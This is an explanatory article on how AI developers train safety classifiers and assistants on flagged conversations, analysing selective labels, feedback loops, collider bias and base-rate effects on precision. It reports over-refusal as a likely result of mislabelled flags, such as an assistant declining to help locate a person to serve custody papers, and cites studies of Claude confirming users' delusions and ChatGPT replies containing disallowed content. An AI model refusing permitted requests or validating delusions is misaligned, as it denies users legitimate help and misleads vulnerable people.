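# Training on flagged and abusive conversations and the biases it brings into safety behavior

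## What a flagged conversation is and what it is used to train

A flagged conversation is an exchange with an AI assistant that a classifier, a keyword rule, a user report or a human reviewer has selected for safety review. The companies behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT review these conversations to enforce their rules. At least one company, Claude's developer Anthropic, also trains models on flagged conversations, and its policy allows this even for users who have opted out of training.

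Developers train on flagged conversations because serious misuse is rare in ordinary traffic, and a system meant to catch it needs real examples. But flagged conversations are a poor sample of how people use an assistant. They contain far more abuse than ordinary use does, and they leave out whatever the flagging system missed. The people who label them often work under strain. A model trained on such data may overestimate how common harm is, or miss the kinds of abuse that nobody flagged. It may also over-refuse, which means declining or blocking requests that the policy allows.

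### From a message to a training example

In a hypothetical conversation, a user asks an assistant how to find her ex-husband's new address. Three messages later, she explains that she has to serve him with custody papers.

The first system to process this exchange is usually a safety classifier, a model separate from the assistant that scores a prompt, a reply or a conversation for policy violations. Anthropic runs such classifiers on both prompts and the assistant's replies. A typical classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the company picks a threshold above which the system raises a flag. The score depends partly on how much text the classifier receives. The request for an address might score high for stalking on its own, and much lower as part of the whole exchange.

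Classifiers are one of several sources of flags. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) also lists reasoning models, hash-matching, blocklists, and reports from users and outsiders. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a case in writing before giving a verdict. A blocklist is the simplest kind of keyword rule, and it flags a listed term whether it appears in a threat, a novel or a news summary. Hash-matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files, so it makes few mistakes but cannot detect illegal files that are not already known.

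How much each source contributes can vary widely. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for previously unknown abuse images produced 2,018. These reports went to an outside body and are not direct evidence about training data, but they show that one detection method can account for most of what a company finds.

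User reports are also biased, because most conversations with an assistant are private, unlike posts on a social network, and the person best placed to report one is the user who took part in it. A user annoyed by a needless refusal has a reason to report it, while someone who has just talked the assistant into giving dangerous help has little. When a user clicks the thumbs-down button, Anthropic may store the entire related conversation, according to its July 2026 privacy policy as captured by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

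Human reviewers mostly get involved after an automated system flags a conversation, though they can also add their own flags when they investigate an account. OpenAI says that its team "may review" flagged content, so a person may never read some flagged conversations. Any training label for those conversations would have to come from a machine.

Suppose a reviewer does open the custody conversation. If her task is enforcement, she is deciding what to do about an account, and OpenAI says that it weighs the severity of a violation, legal requirements and past violations in such decisions. A training label is meant to record only whether the text breaks the policy. A team that reused enforcement outcomes as labels would be training its classifier on decisions that rested partly on an account's history, which the text does not contain. It is unknown whether any company does this, but it would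 be the easy way to get labels.

According to the ConductAtlas capture, Anthropic separates the flagged text from the user's ID before training, but keeps the option of linking them again to enforce its terms. The training example therefore has only some text, a label and perhaps a policy category. Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, an older statement, set a maximum of two years for keeping prompts and outputs that its classifiers had flagged, and seven years for the classifiers' scores.

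### Measuring the flag

Four measures recur in the study of flagged data. We can define them with a table of invented counts for 100,000 conversations whose true status is known.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of conversations in all ordinary traffic that are harmful, here 1,000 out of 100,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, 800 out of 2,780, or about 29%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the system flags, 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the system flags, 1,980 out of 99,000, or 2%.

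With a false positive rate of 2%, about seven in ten flagged conversations are harmless, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1 and even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the harmful conversations do. The share of harmful conversations is still almost 29 times higher in the flagged pool than in the traffic it came from. If a team builds its training set only from flags that reviewers confirm, it ends up with 800 harmful examples and has to find harmless ones elsewhere.

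Labelling the flagged column is enough to calculate precision, but calculating recall also requires finding the 200 missed conversations among the 97,020 harmless ones in the other column. Microsoft says it tracks precision, recall, under-blocking and over-blocking for Bing's filters, and that human reviewers oversee the figures.

Enforcement statistics are a weak substitute for an error rate for flags. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans. But people who deserved a ban may appeal anyway, and many with a good case never do. Some bans also have nothing to do with harmful content, since Anthropic can ban an account for use from an unsupported region.

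### Three uses of the same example

The custody conversation, once labelled, can go to three different places, and a mistake in it does different damage in each.

The most direct use of flagged conversations is to train a safety classifier. Each example is a text with a label, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores are close to the labels. If the reviewer marked the conversation as stalking, the classifier will tend to score similar questions higher. The result depends on which texts are in the set and whether their labels are right. The trained classifier then flags new conversations, which supply the next round of examples.

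Training the assistant's own replies takes more work, because a "harmful" label does not specify what the assistant should have written. In refusal training, developers pair harmful requests with replies that decline them, and the assistant learns to produce such replies. Developers can also use a reward model, which scores replies. They usually build it from human judgements of several answers to the same prompt, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Anthropic says its reviewers judge candidate responses on helpfulness and accuracy as well as safety, so a needless refusal can in principle score lower.

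Here the mislabelled custody case would push the assistant towards declining questions about how to locate a person. Some of the people asking will be stalkers, but others serve court papers or have lost touch with a brother. This error is also harder to undo than a classifier's. An engineer can make an overactive classifier less sensitive in an afternoon by raising its threshold, without retraining it. No single threshold controls an assistant's tendency to refuse, so its developers have to train it further or change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

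The remaining use is testing. Anthropic runs its models through standard question sets that check their ability and safety, and flagged conversations are an obvious source of realistic questions. A test changes only what developers believe about the model, and it can mislead them badly when the system under test selected the questions. Suppose the company builds a test from the 2,780 flagged conversations in the table above and runs the same classifier on it. The classifier flags all of them again, so its measured recall is 100% when the true figure is 80%, and its measured false positive rate is 100% when the true figure is 2%. The test is useless for measuring either rate, even though the labels in this example are correct. A new classifier would not flag exactly the same conversations, but its test would still lack the harmful ones that the old classifier missed.

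### What companies say about training on flagged data

Anthropic has published the most explicit terms on the subject, and they have changed. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Anthropic did not train on users' conversations by default. It made an exception for conversations flagged for "Trust & Safety review", which it could use to get better at detecting violations and enforcing its usage policy, "including training models for use by our Trust and Safety team". The February 2025 version kept this exception.

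In August 2025, Anthropic reversed its default and would now train on consumer conversations unless the user switched the setting off. It could still use flagged conversations if the user did so. Wheeler (2025) recorded the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, which keeps past versions of companies' terms. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose.

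By January 2026 the stated purposes were also wider. In the text that ConductAtlas captured, Anthropic says it will use flagged conversations for "model improvement", even if the user has opted out, to detect harmful content, enforce its policies "or advance AI safety research". The 2024 clause did not include research, which is a much looser category than enforcement and could cover experiments on almost any model.

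The purposes for which conversations can be used after an opt-out must have widened between February 2025 and January 2026, most likely in the same revision that switched the default. The machine-written change notes in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* attribute the expansion to the July 2026 revision, but the tracker's own side-by-side comparison shows that the January text already contains the clause in nearly identical words. The July revision did change a neighbouring passage on separating text from user IDs. That passage used to cover content flagged for potentially violating the usage policy, and now covers content flagged "for harmful content or for potentially violating our policies". The policy in force in late 2026 is dated September 10, and the changes that the tracker records in it concern users in South Korea.

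None of the summaries in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the company's log of revisions, mentions the clause on flagged conversations. In the July 2026 entry, Anthropic tells users that they can control whether their conversations improve its models, which is true of most conversations but not of flagged ones.

Business customers have different terms. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, written for companies and developers who pay for access, rules out training on their conversations unless they opt in or send feedback, and lists no exception for flagged conversations. If Anthropic follows both its consumer and business terms as written, its flagged training data comes almost entirely from consumer accounts. A classifier trained on that data and applied to business traffic would have to process a lot of material unlike anything in its training set,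 such as automated requests or a hospital's internal documents.

For over-refusal, it matters most whether flagged conversations train Claude itself or only the safety systems around it. Anthropic's documents support both readings. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, in the consumer version of the help page, supports the narrower one. It still gives the purpose as improving detection and enforcement, including training models for the Safeguards team, which handles misuse. The privacy policy likewise refers to training "trust and safety internal classification and generative models". A generative model writes text, so this passage covers more than classifiers, but it could mean either an assistant or a model that writes practice examples for a classifier. The 2024 policy was already this broad, listing "internal generative models" separately after the trust and safety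 classifiers.

Other passages are broader. The consumer terms, also captured by ConductAtlas, use "model training" where the privacy policy uses "model improvement". Anthropic's companion policy on model training lists conversations flagged for violating the usage policy among its sources of training data. It allows any of these sources to be used at any stage, from pre-training, in which a model first learns language from huge amounts of text, to the later stage that makes Claude "helpful and safe". Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that when its detection processes flag a problem, the safety team can work with the teams that fine-tune Claude on solutions such as updating the reward models.

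These passages show that Anthropic has given itself permission to train Claude on flagged conversations, but not that it does so. The reward-model passage comes closest to showing this, but a team could update a reward model with newly written examples of the same problem without putting any user's words in the training set.

OpenAI's moderation page describes detection, enforcement and appeals in detail but does not mention training on flagged content, although OpenAI researchers published an account in 2023 of how they picked real traffic to train a moderation classifier. Other AI companies are no more open about their practices. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports on a study of 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies used chats for training by default, and the researchers, led by the privacy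 scholar Jennifer King, found that the policies lacked essential information about the companies' practices.

The Anthropic and OpenAI documents described here do not report how many flagged conversations enter training or what share of them a human has labelled. They also do not report how many classifiers, keyword rules and users each flagged, or how many ordinary conversations the developers added for balance. Without knowing this mix, an outsider cannot work out how far a company's training data departs from its traffic, even if they know the base rate.

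## How flagging selects the training examples

A harmful conversation that nobody flags rarely gets a label, because reviewers mostly read flagged conversations. A company's labels are therefore selective labels, meaning they exist only for cases sent to review by an earlier decision, here the flag. Unflagged harm is missing from both the training data and the test data for the next classifier.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, and doctors choose them partly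 because they look ill, a study of those patients will give a wrong estimate of a cheaper test's accuracy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the affected fields, along with credit, hiring and policing.

Moderation is an easier case than bail because missing labels can sometimes be recovered. A jailed defendant has no chance to miss a hearing, so no one can observe whether they would have. An unflagged conversation may stay on the company's servers for weeks or months, and a reviewer could still read and label it. Random audits, which a later section covers, collect some of the missing labels this way.

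### Why recall on labelled data is too high

Suppose an assistant's traffic contains 100 harmful conversations. Fifty are explicitly abusive, with slurs or open threats, and 50 are implicitly abusive, with insinuation or coded language. The flagging system catches 90% of the explicit conversations and 10% of the implicit ones, and reviewers correctly label every conversation it catches.

| | Harmful | Flagged and labelled | Never labelled |
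|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Explicit | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Implicit | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The flagging system's true recall is 50%. Explicit abuse makes up 90% of the labelled harm but only half of the real harm. As in the earlier example, testing the system on its own flags would give a recall of 100%.

The same labels can also lead the company to choose the wrong replacement. Suppose one classifier catches 80% of explicit abuse and 60% of implicit abuse, for a true recall of 70%. Another catches 96% of explicit abuse and 10% of implicit abuse, for a true recall of 53%. On the 50 labelled conversations, the better classifier should find about 39 and the worse one about 44, so their measured recall is 78% and 87%. Both figures are too high, and the worse classifier scores higher.

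This arithmetic assumes that, within both the explicit and the implicit groups, the conversations the old system caught are no easier to detect than those it missed. They probably are easier, which would inflate the measured recall further.

In *Human-in-the-loop ML systems for platform integrity*, Nihit Desai, a co-founder of the data-labelling company Refuel.AI, recommends a partial remedy for social platforms. People label a sample of what only the new model flags, to estimate how many more violations it catches. In the example, the better candidate would flag 31 harmful conversations that the old system missed, 27 of them implicit. The company would see the improvement, but 19 harmful conversations that neither system flags would still have no label.

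A formula from *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for training on incomplete labels, gives the general relation:

f_labelled(x) = (e(x) / c) × f_harmful(x)

Here f_harmful(x) is the share of all harmful conversations that are of kind x, and f_labelled(x) is the same share among labelled harmful conversations. e(x) is the chance that a harmful conversation of kind x gets a label, and c is the share of all harmful conversations that get a label. For explicit abuse in the example, the formula gives 0.9 / 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.9.

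If the company knows the catch rates, it can divide them out of the formula by counting each labelled implicit conversation ten times and each explicit one about 1.1 times, which brings both kinds back to 50. But weighting can't restore a kind of abuse that the system never flags, because there are no examples to weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data record everything that influenced the earlier decision.

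The 90% and 10% are invented, but real moderation systems have a similar gap. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent over five million queries to commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. All five missed too much implicit hate speech, especially when aimed at LGBTQIA+ people. They also often relied on identity terms such as "black", and flagged too many replies that argued against hate speech or used reclaimed slurs. The audit gives dates for only two models, both from 2023, so current services may do better.

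The audit does not show why the services miss implicit abuse. *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an earlier audit of such services, suggests that the available training data has too few implicit examples. Selective labels would produce this shortage, but implicit abuse is also harder to recognize, and an outside audit cannot separate the two causes.

Anthropic has studied its unflagged traffic with Clio, a system that summarizes conversations and groups them by topic, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. *Clio* (2024) compared these groups with the flags and found that the safety classifiers flagged some groups too little and others too much. The method needs a pattern that recurs across many conversations, so it cannot find a single case of extreme misuse.

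### Training on flagged harm and ordinary traffic

A classifier needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. In one common design, the harmful examples are flagged conversations that reviewers confirmed as harmful, and the harmless examples are ordinary traffic, which the team assumes to be harmless. This saves reviewing work, since nobody has to read the ordinary conversations, and it gives the classifier examples of normal use.

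Suppose the 100 harmful conversations above come from a total of 10,000. The team labels the 50 confirmed ones as harmful and the other 9,950 as harmless. Only 50 of those 9,950 labels are wrong, or about 0.5%, but 45 of the 50 errors are on conversations with implicit abuse. The training set contains only 50 such conversations, so 90% of them are labeled "harmless".

A classifier that fitted these labels as closely as possible would score explicit abuse at 0.9 and implicit abuse at 0.1, the rates at which the old flagging system caught each. It would have learned to predict which conversations get flagged, and harm would raise its scores only to the extent that it leads to a flag.

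Retraining can then widen the gap while the numbers on the company's dashboard still look excellent. If the company sets the threshold at 0.5, the new classifier catches all of the explicit abuse and none of the implicit abuse. Recall is still 50%, but all of the labelled harm in the next round is explicit, so a classifier trained only on that round has no implicit examples to learn from.

A threshold of 0.05 would avoid this in the idealized example, because harmless conversations score 0 and both kinds of abuse score higher. Real implicit abuse resembles harmless conversation, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag many ordinary conversations. A company that keeps its old labels still has the five implicit examples from the first round. Whether the loop occurs and how bad it gets depend on the threshold, the old data and whether any labels come from outside the flagging system.

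Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) studied this training design in general in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. They note that people may label the positive examples that are easier to get or "more obviously positive". In their experiments, accounting for such selection improved the classifiers, even when they did not know exactly how the selection worked.

In the best-known analysis of the feedback loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and Friedler (2017) modelled a system that sends officers to neighbourhoods according to past crime data and then learns from the crimes those officers discover. They proved that it can keep sending police to the same places whatever the true crime rates are. If the system also learns from crimes that residents report, the loop is weaker but does not disappear. User reports are the equivalent for an assistant,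 but they are likely to help less because people who misuse an assistant have little reason to report themselves.

The loop does not always make bias grow without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures with too many dogs, then repeatedly added 5,000 more, of which the model had labelled either 50% or 80%. The bias grew, but the process stayed stable, as the paper's theory had predicted. The result applies most directly to flagged conversations that no person reads, where a model also supplies the label. Neither study measured an assistant's flagging system, so the loop in such systems is still only inferred from the mechanism.

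### Training on flagged harm and flagged harmless conversations

The other design trains only on flagged conversations that reviewers have read, using the flags they confirmed as harmful examples and the flags they rejected as harmless ones. All the labels come from people, and the harmless examples are the false positives that the company most wants its next classifier to avoid. But the training set contains no ordinary traffic, which can reverse the correlation between a feature of the text and harm.

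Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations contain a slur, 100 are harmful, and the two are independent, so 10 conversations have both. Many of the slurs might occur in history homework or in a user's account of being insulted. A keyword rule flags the 100 conversations that contain a slur, while a perfect classifier flags the 100 that are harmful.

Of the company's 190 flagged conversations, 90 contain a slur but are harmless, 90 are harmful but contain no slur, and 10 are both harmful and contain a slur. So 10% of the flagged conversations with a slur are harmful, while all of those without one are, because nothing else could have raised the flag. In the flagged data, a slur is therefore strong evidence that a conversation is harmless, although it is no evidence either way in the company's traffic as a whole.

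A classifier that learned the rule "harmful unless it contains a slur" would be right on 180 of the 190 flagged conversations, or 95%. In the full traffic, the same rule would label 900 out of 1,000 conversations as harmful. Only 90 of those would actually be harmful, which is no better than picking at random.

The choice of harmless examples decides what the slur seems to mean:

| Source of the harmless examples | Harmful, among conversations with a slur | Harmful, among conversations without one |
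|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged conversations only | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Unflagged conversations only | 10 of 10 (100%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| All traffic | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |

The middle row is the ordinary-traffic design, except that the team leaves out everything flagged. The keyword rule has removed every harmless conversation with a slur, so a classifier trained this way would treat a slur as proof of harm and flag the history homework every time. Of the three, only harmless examples from all traffic give the correct answer.

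Statisticians call the effect in the top row Berkson's bias or collider bias. *Why entanglement?* (2022), a physics paper, illustrates it with a hospital ward that admits only patients with one of two rare viruses. A patient on the ward who does not have the first virus must have the second, so the admission rule alone makes avoiding one virus seem to cause infection with the other.

*Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) applies the idea to neural networks, which tend to learn whichever signal is easiest to pick up. If that signal is misleading, a network may rely on it and never learn the real one. The presence of a slur is one of the easiest signals to pick up in text.

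The reversal also occurs with more realistic numbers. Few real systems flag every slur and every harmful conversation, and slurs and abuse occur together more often than chance. Suppose 30% of conversations with a slur are harmful, compared with 5% of the others, so harm is six times as likely in a conversation with a slur. The keyword rule flags every slur, and its flags are right 30% of the time. If the classifier that produces the remaining flags is right 60% of the time, a flagged conversation with a slur is half as likely to be harmful as a flagged one without. The reversal requires only that the keyword rule be less precise than the other sources of flags.

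Training on flagged conversations suits a classifier that will only see flagged conversations. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes this arrangement in some of OpenAI's systems, where small, fast classifiers pick out content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews it. If flagged conversations that contain a slur are mostly false alarms, that pattern is useful for the second-stage model to learn. It becomes harmful if the company changes what the first stage flags, or reuses the training data for a classifier that reads everything.

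### How OpenAI chose examples for its moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its free moderation service for developers. OpenAI has since replaced the model, but the paper explains in unusual detail how a company selects real traffic for training.

The classifier scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It had three more categories for severe cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Annotators reading prompts at random would have to go through almost six million to collect 1,000 hateful threats.

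The team began each round by drawing a large random sample of production text and masking personal information. The latest version of the classifier scored it all, and three streams then chose what people would label:

- The random stream took samples regardless of score, so that part of the data still resembled real traffic.
- The high-score stream drew at random from samples above a threshold in each category, where harm was likely.
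- The uncertainty stream took samples with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure.

The team merged the streams and weighted each group of similar samples by the square root of its size so that large groups did not dominate. A group 100 times larger than another got only ten times the weight.

Using a model to select its own next training examples in this way is called active learning. Unlike training on flags, it gives any text in the original draw some chance of selection. But harm that the classifier confidently scores as harmless can enter only through the random stream. If hateful threats make up 0.017% of texts, a batch of 2,000 random samples would contain one about a third of the time. The random stream could therefore reveal common blind spots but would be nearly useless for the rarest categories. Markov and colleagues changed the mix of streams over time and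 do not report the proportions.

One experiment compared active learning with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current classifier scored 500,000 production samples, and the researchers chose about 2,000 of them to label and add to the training set. About 40% of the samples that active learning selected were undesired in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

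| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |

The gain of up to 22 times is for hateful threats and depends on very few cases. If the percentages cover all three rounds, or about 6,000 samples, random selection found about two hateful threats and active learning found about 40. One threat more or fewer in the random group would change the ratio a lot. The overall result is much more reliable because it compares 40% with 3.4% over thousands of samples.

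The classifiers trained with active learning also performed better, by up to ten times in rare categories according to the paper. The researchers measured this on about 5,500 production samples but did not explain how they chose them. A random set of that size would contain only about two hateful threats, too few to measure performance in that category. If they used classifier scores to find more threats, the test would have the same problem as the earlier test on flagged data. Enriching a sample this way also raises the probabilities that a classifier assigns to harm, which requires a separate correction.

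#### The audit rule

Markov and colleagues found that they learned little about their annotators from checking random labels, because harm is so rare that an annotator who marked everything as harmless would still agree with an auditor almost all the time. Instead, they picked ten samples per category that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. Auditors relabelled these, and the team calculated an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, using the auditors' labels as the truth.

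The ten undesired samples reveal harmless text that annotators wrongly marked. The ten high-scoring samples are used to estimate recall by revealing harm that annotators overlooked, but they can only reveal harm that the classifier scored highly. If the classifier gives a veiled threat a score of 0.1 and an annotator also misses it, the audit will never include it.

The team also used the classifier to find wrong labels. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a random portion of the samples where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, annotators relabeled the whole group. This method catches scattered mistakes well but is weaker against errors that appear throughout both halves, because both models will have learned them.

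#### The "all immigrants." error

The classifier sometimes marked the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful. Markov and colleagues traced this to 21 training examples containing the phrase, 17 of them undesired and only 4 safe. One of the safe examples warned that threatening to kill all immigrants would lead to jail. The examples came from a published set of test sentences for hate speech detection, not from flagged traffic, but a lopsided set of flagged conversations would probably teach a classifier to make the same kind of mistake.

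To find such shortcuts, the team removed words from training examples one at a time until the classifier's score fell below 0.8. This cut the average example from 722 characters to 16, leaving the fragment that drove the prediction. Using keywords and other companies' moderation services, the team judged about 97% of the fragments to be truly unsafe. That figure may be too high, because Hartmann and colleagues later found commercial moderation services relying on identity terms, and a service with the same bias as the classifier would make the same mistakes.

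Testers found related errors by hand. The classifier scored "I hate black cats!" as hateful, and an earlier version did the same with "black women." The team added 69,000 synthetic examples built from templates that tended to cause false positives. For instance, "[subject] is selfish" was labeled hateful when the subject was an ethnic group and safe when it was an object, such as a black blanket. The classifier therefore had to learn the combination of insult and subject instead of relying on the insult or the identity term alone.

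Markov and colleagues report that this reduced the bias "to some degree", without giving an error rate for phrases like "black women." or "all immigrants." They do give the effect on overall performance. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifiers below all faced the same production test set:

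| Category | About 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled production samples also added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples improved detection of hate, which they were designed for, but did little or nothing for self-harm and graphic violence. Real traffic helped in every category, usually far more than the synthetic examples did. This is the best argument for training on users' conversations, despite the selection problems. Production text was typically much longer than the public examples, which often came from Wikipedia or Twitter, and classifiers trained only on public data performed poorly on it.

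The team also used 100,000 unlabelled production samples to train the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. With only public labels, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the classifier had labelled production samples to learn from, the technique gave almost no benefit, and it made performance on hate slightly worse.

### What OpenAI has published since

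OpenAI replaced this classifier in September 2024 with one based on GPT-4o. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced support for images, new categories for advice on wrongdoing, and scores that better match the true probability of a violation. The new model did 42% better than the old one on a test in 40 languages.

The basic method for choosing examples seems to have stayed the same. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a loop of de-identified real-world data, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic examples, but does not report how much of the data comes from each. As evidence on bias, it repeats the earlier model's improvement from 0.417 to 0.551. Its performance figures come from public test sets.

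Safety Reasoner instead reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI can change the policy without collecting thousands of new labelled examples, so the model depends less on what past systems flagged. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Running the reasoning model on everything would also cost too much, and where smaller classifiers choose what it reads, it cannot catch the violations they miss.

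OpenAI reports in the system card for its image generator, *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, that it retrained a safety model to address feedback it had collected and based its tests on harms it had seen in production. Such tests may leave out harms that nobody noticed.

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, and the card reports missed cases in detail. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classifier's main signal caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The cause is unknown. If a company gathered new training images only through this classifier, it would collect roughly 30% fewer images of Black children than their true share warrants, and the next model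 would have fewer examples of the images this one misses most often.

The test images came from past cases, through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. They don't include images that no one has found or reported, so even the 61% could be too high.

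## What a raised share of harmful examples does to predicted probabilities

A classifier trained on a sample where harmful examples are more common than in ordinary traffic learns that harm is common, so its scores are too high for ordinary conversations. Testing on such a sample is also misleading, because a classifier can look nearly perfect when half the test examples are harmful and still be wrong about most of the conversations it marks as harmful in use. Both errors follow from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence changes a probability. Simple arithmetic corrects them if the sample differs from ordinary traffic only in its share of harmful examples, but samples built from flags differ in other ways too.

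### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. In a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier marks 950 of them. It also marks 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 marked conversations are harmful, so precision is about 9%.

On a test set of 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, the same classifier flags 475 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones as harmful, for a precision of about 99%.

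If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the base rate, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The relation is simpler in odds. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Then:

odds of harm after a mark = (r / f) × odds of harm before it

Here r / f is 95, so a mark multiplies the odds by 95 at any base rate. The odds rise from 1:1 to 95:1 in the test set, but reach only 95:999 in traffic, where they start at 1:999.

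A false positive rate of 1% is realistic. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a detector called HERALD on seven sets of harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged 1.1% to 1.4% of them on average, depending on the language model it was paired with.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that unfold over several messages. It caught 534 of 588 attack conversations and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, for a precision of 81.5%. The paper treats this as evidence that the detector is specific enough for production use, but the precision depends on the share of attacks in the test, which was 5.5%. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 13 false alarms for every attack caught, and precision would be about 7%.

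### How rare harm is in company figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal thoughts or plans, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, and for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, 0.15% and 0.03%. The base rate for a classifier that scores single messages is therefore much lower than the share of users affected.

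Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", such as Claude confirming a user's delusion, in 0.076% of these conversations, and severe user vulnerability in about one in 300. They filtered out users with malicious intent, so these figures are of little use for estimating deliberate misuse.

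*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports how often ChatGPT's own replies contained disallowed content. With GPT-5.4, 63.4 replies per 100,000 contained disallowed harassment, 12.3 contained sexual content involving minors and 3.7 contained self-harm content. The sample came from users who allow training on their data and excluded business customers and temporary chats.

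The last column below shows the precision the example classifier would have at each of these rates, given its 95% recall and 1% false positive rate.

| What the company measured | Unit | Share | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Emotional attachment | Messages | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| Harassment by GPT-5.4 | Replies | 0.063% | 5.7% |
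| Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 0.076% | 6.7% |
| Severe user vulnerability | Conversations | 0.33% | 24% |

Many of these cases involve people in distress who have broken no rule, but the same arithmetic applies. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The shares come from automated classifiers, which also make mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model has a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half of what it flags is a mistake. Pinterest's experts usually find that these mistakes are borderline rather than plainly harmless.

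Pinterest can correct its estimate with a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (marked share − f) / (r − f)

The example classifier marks 1.094% of traffic, and the formula recovers the true base rate of 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to f, the false positive rate. A team that believed f was 1.05% would estimate a base rate of 0.05%, half the true value, and a team that believed it was 1.1% would get a negative number.

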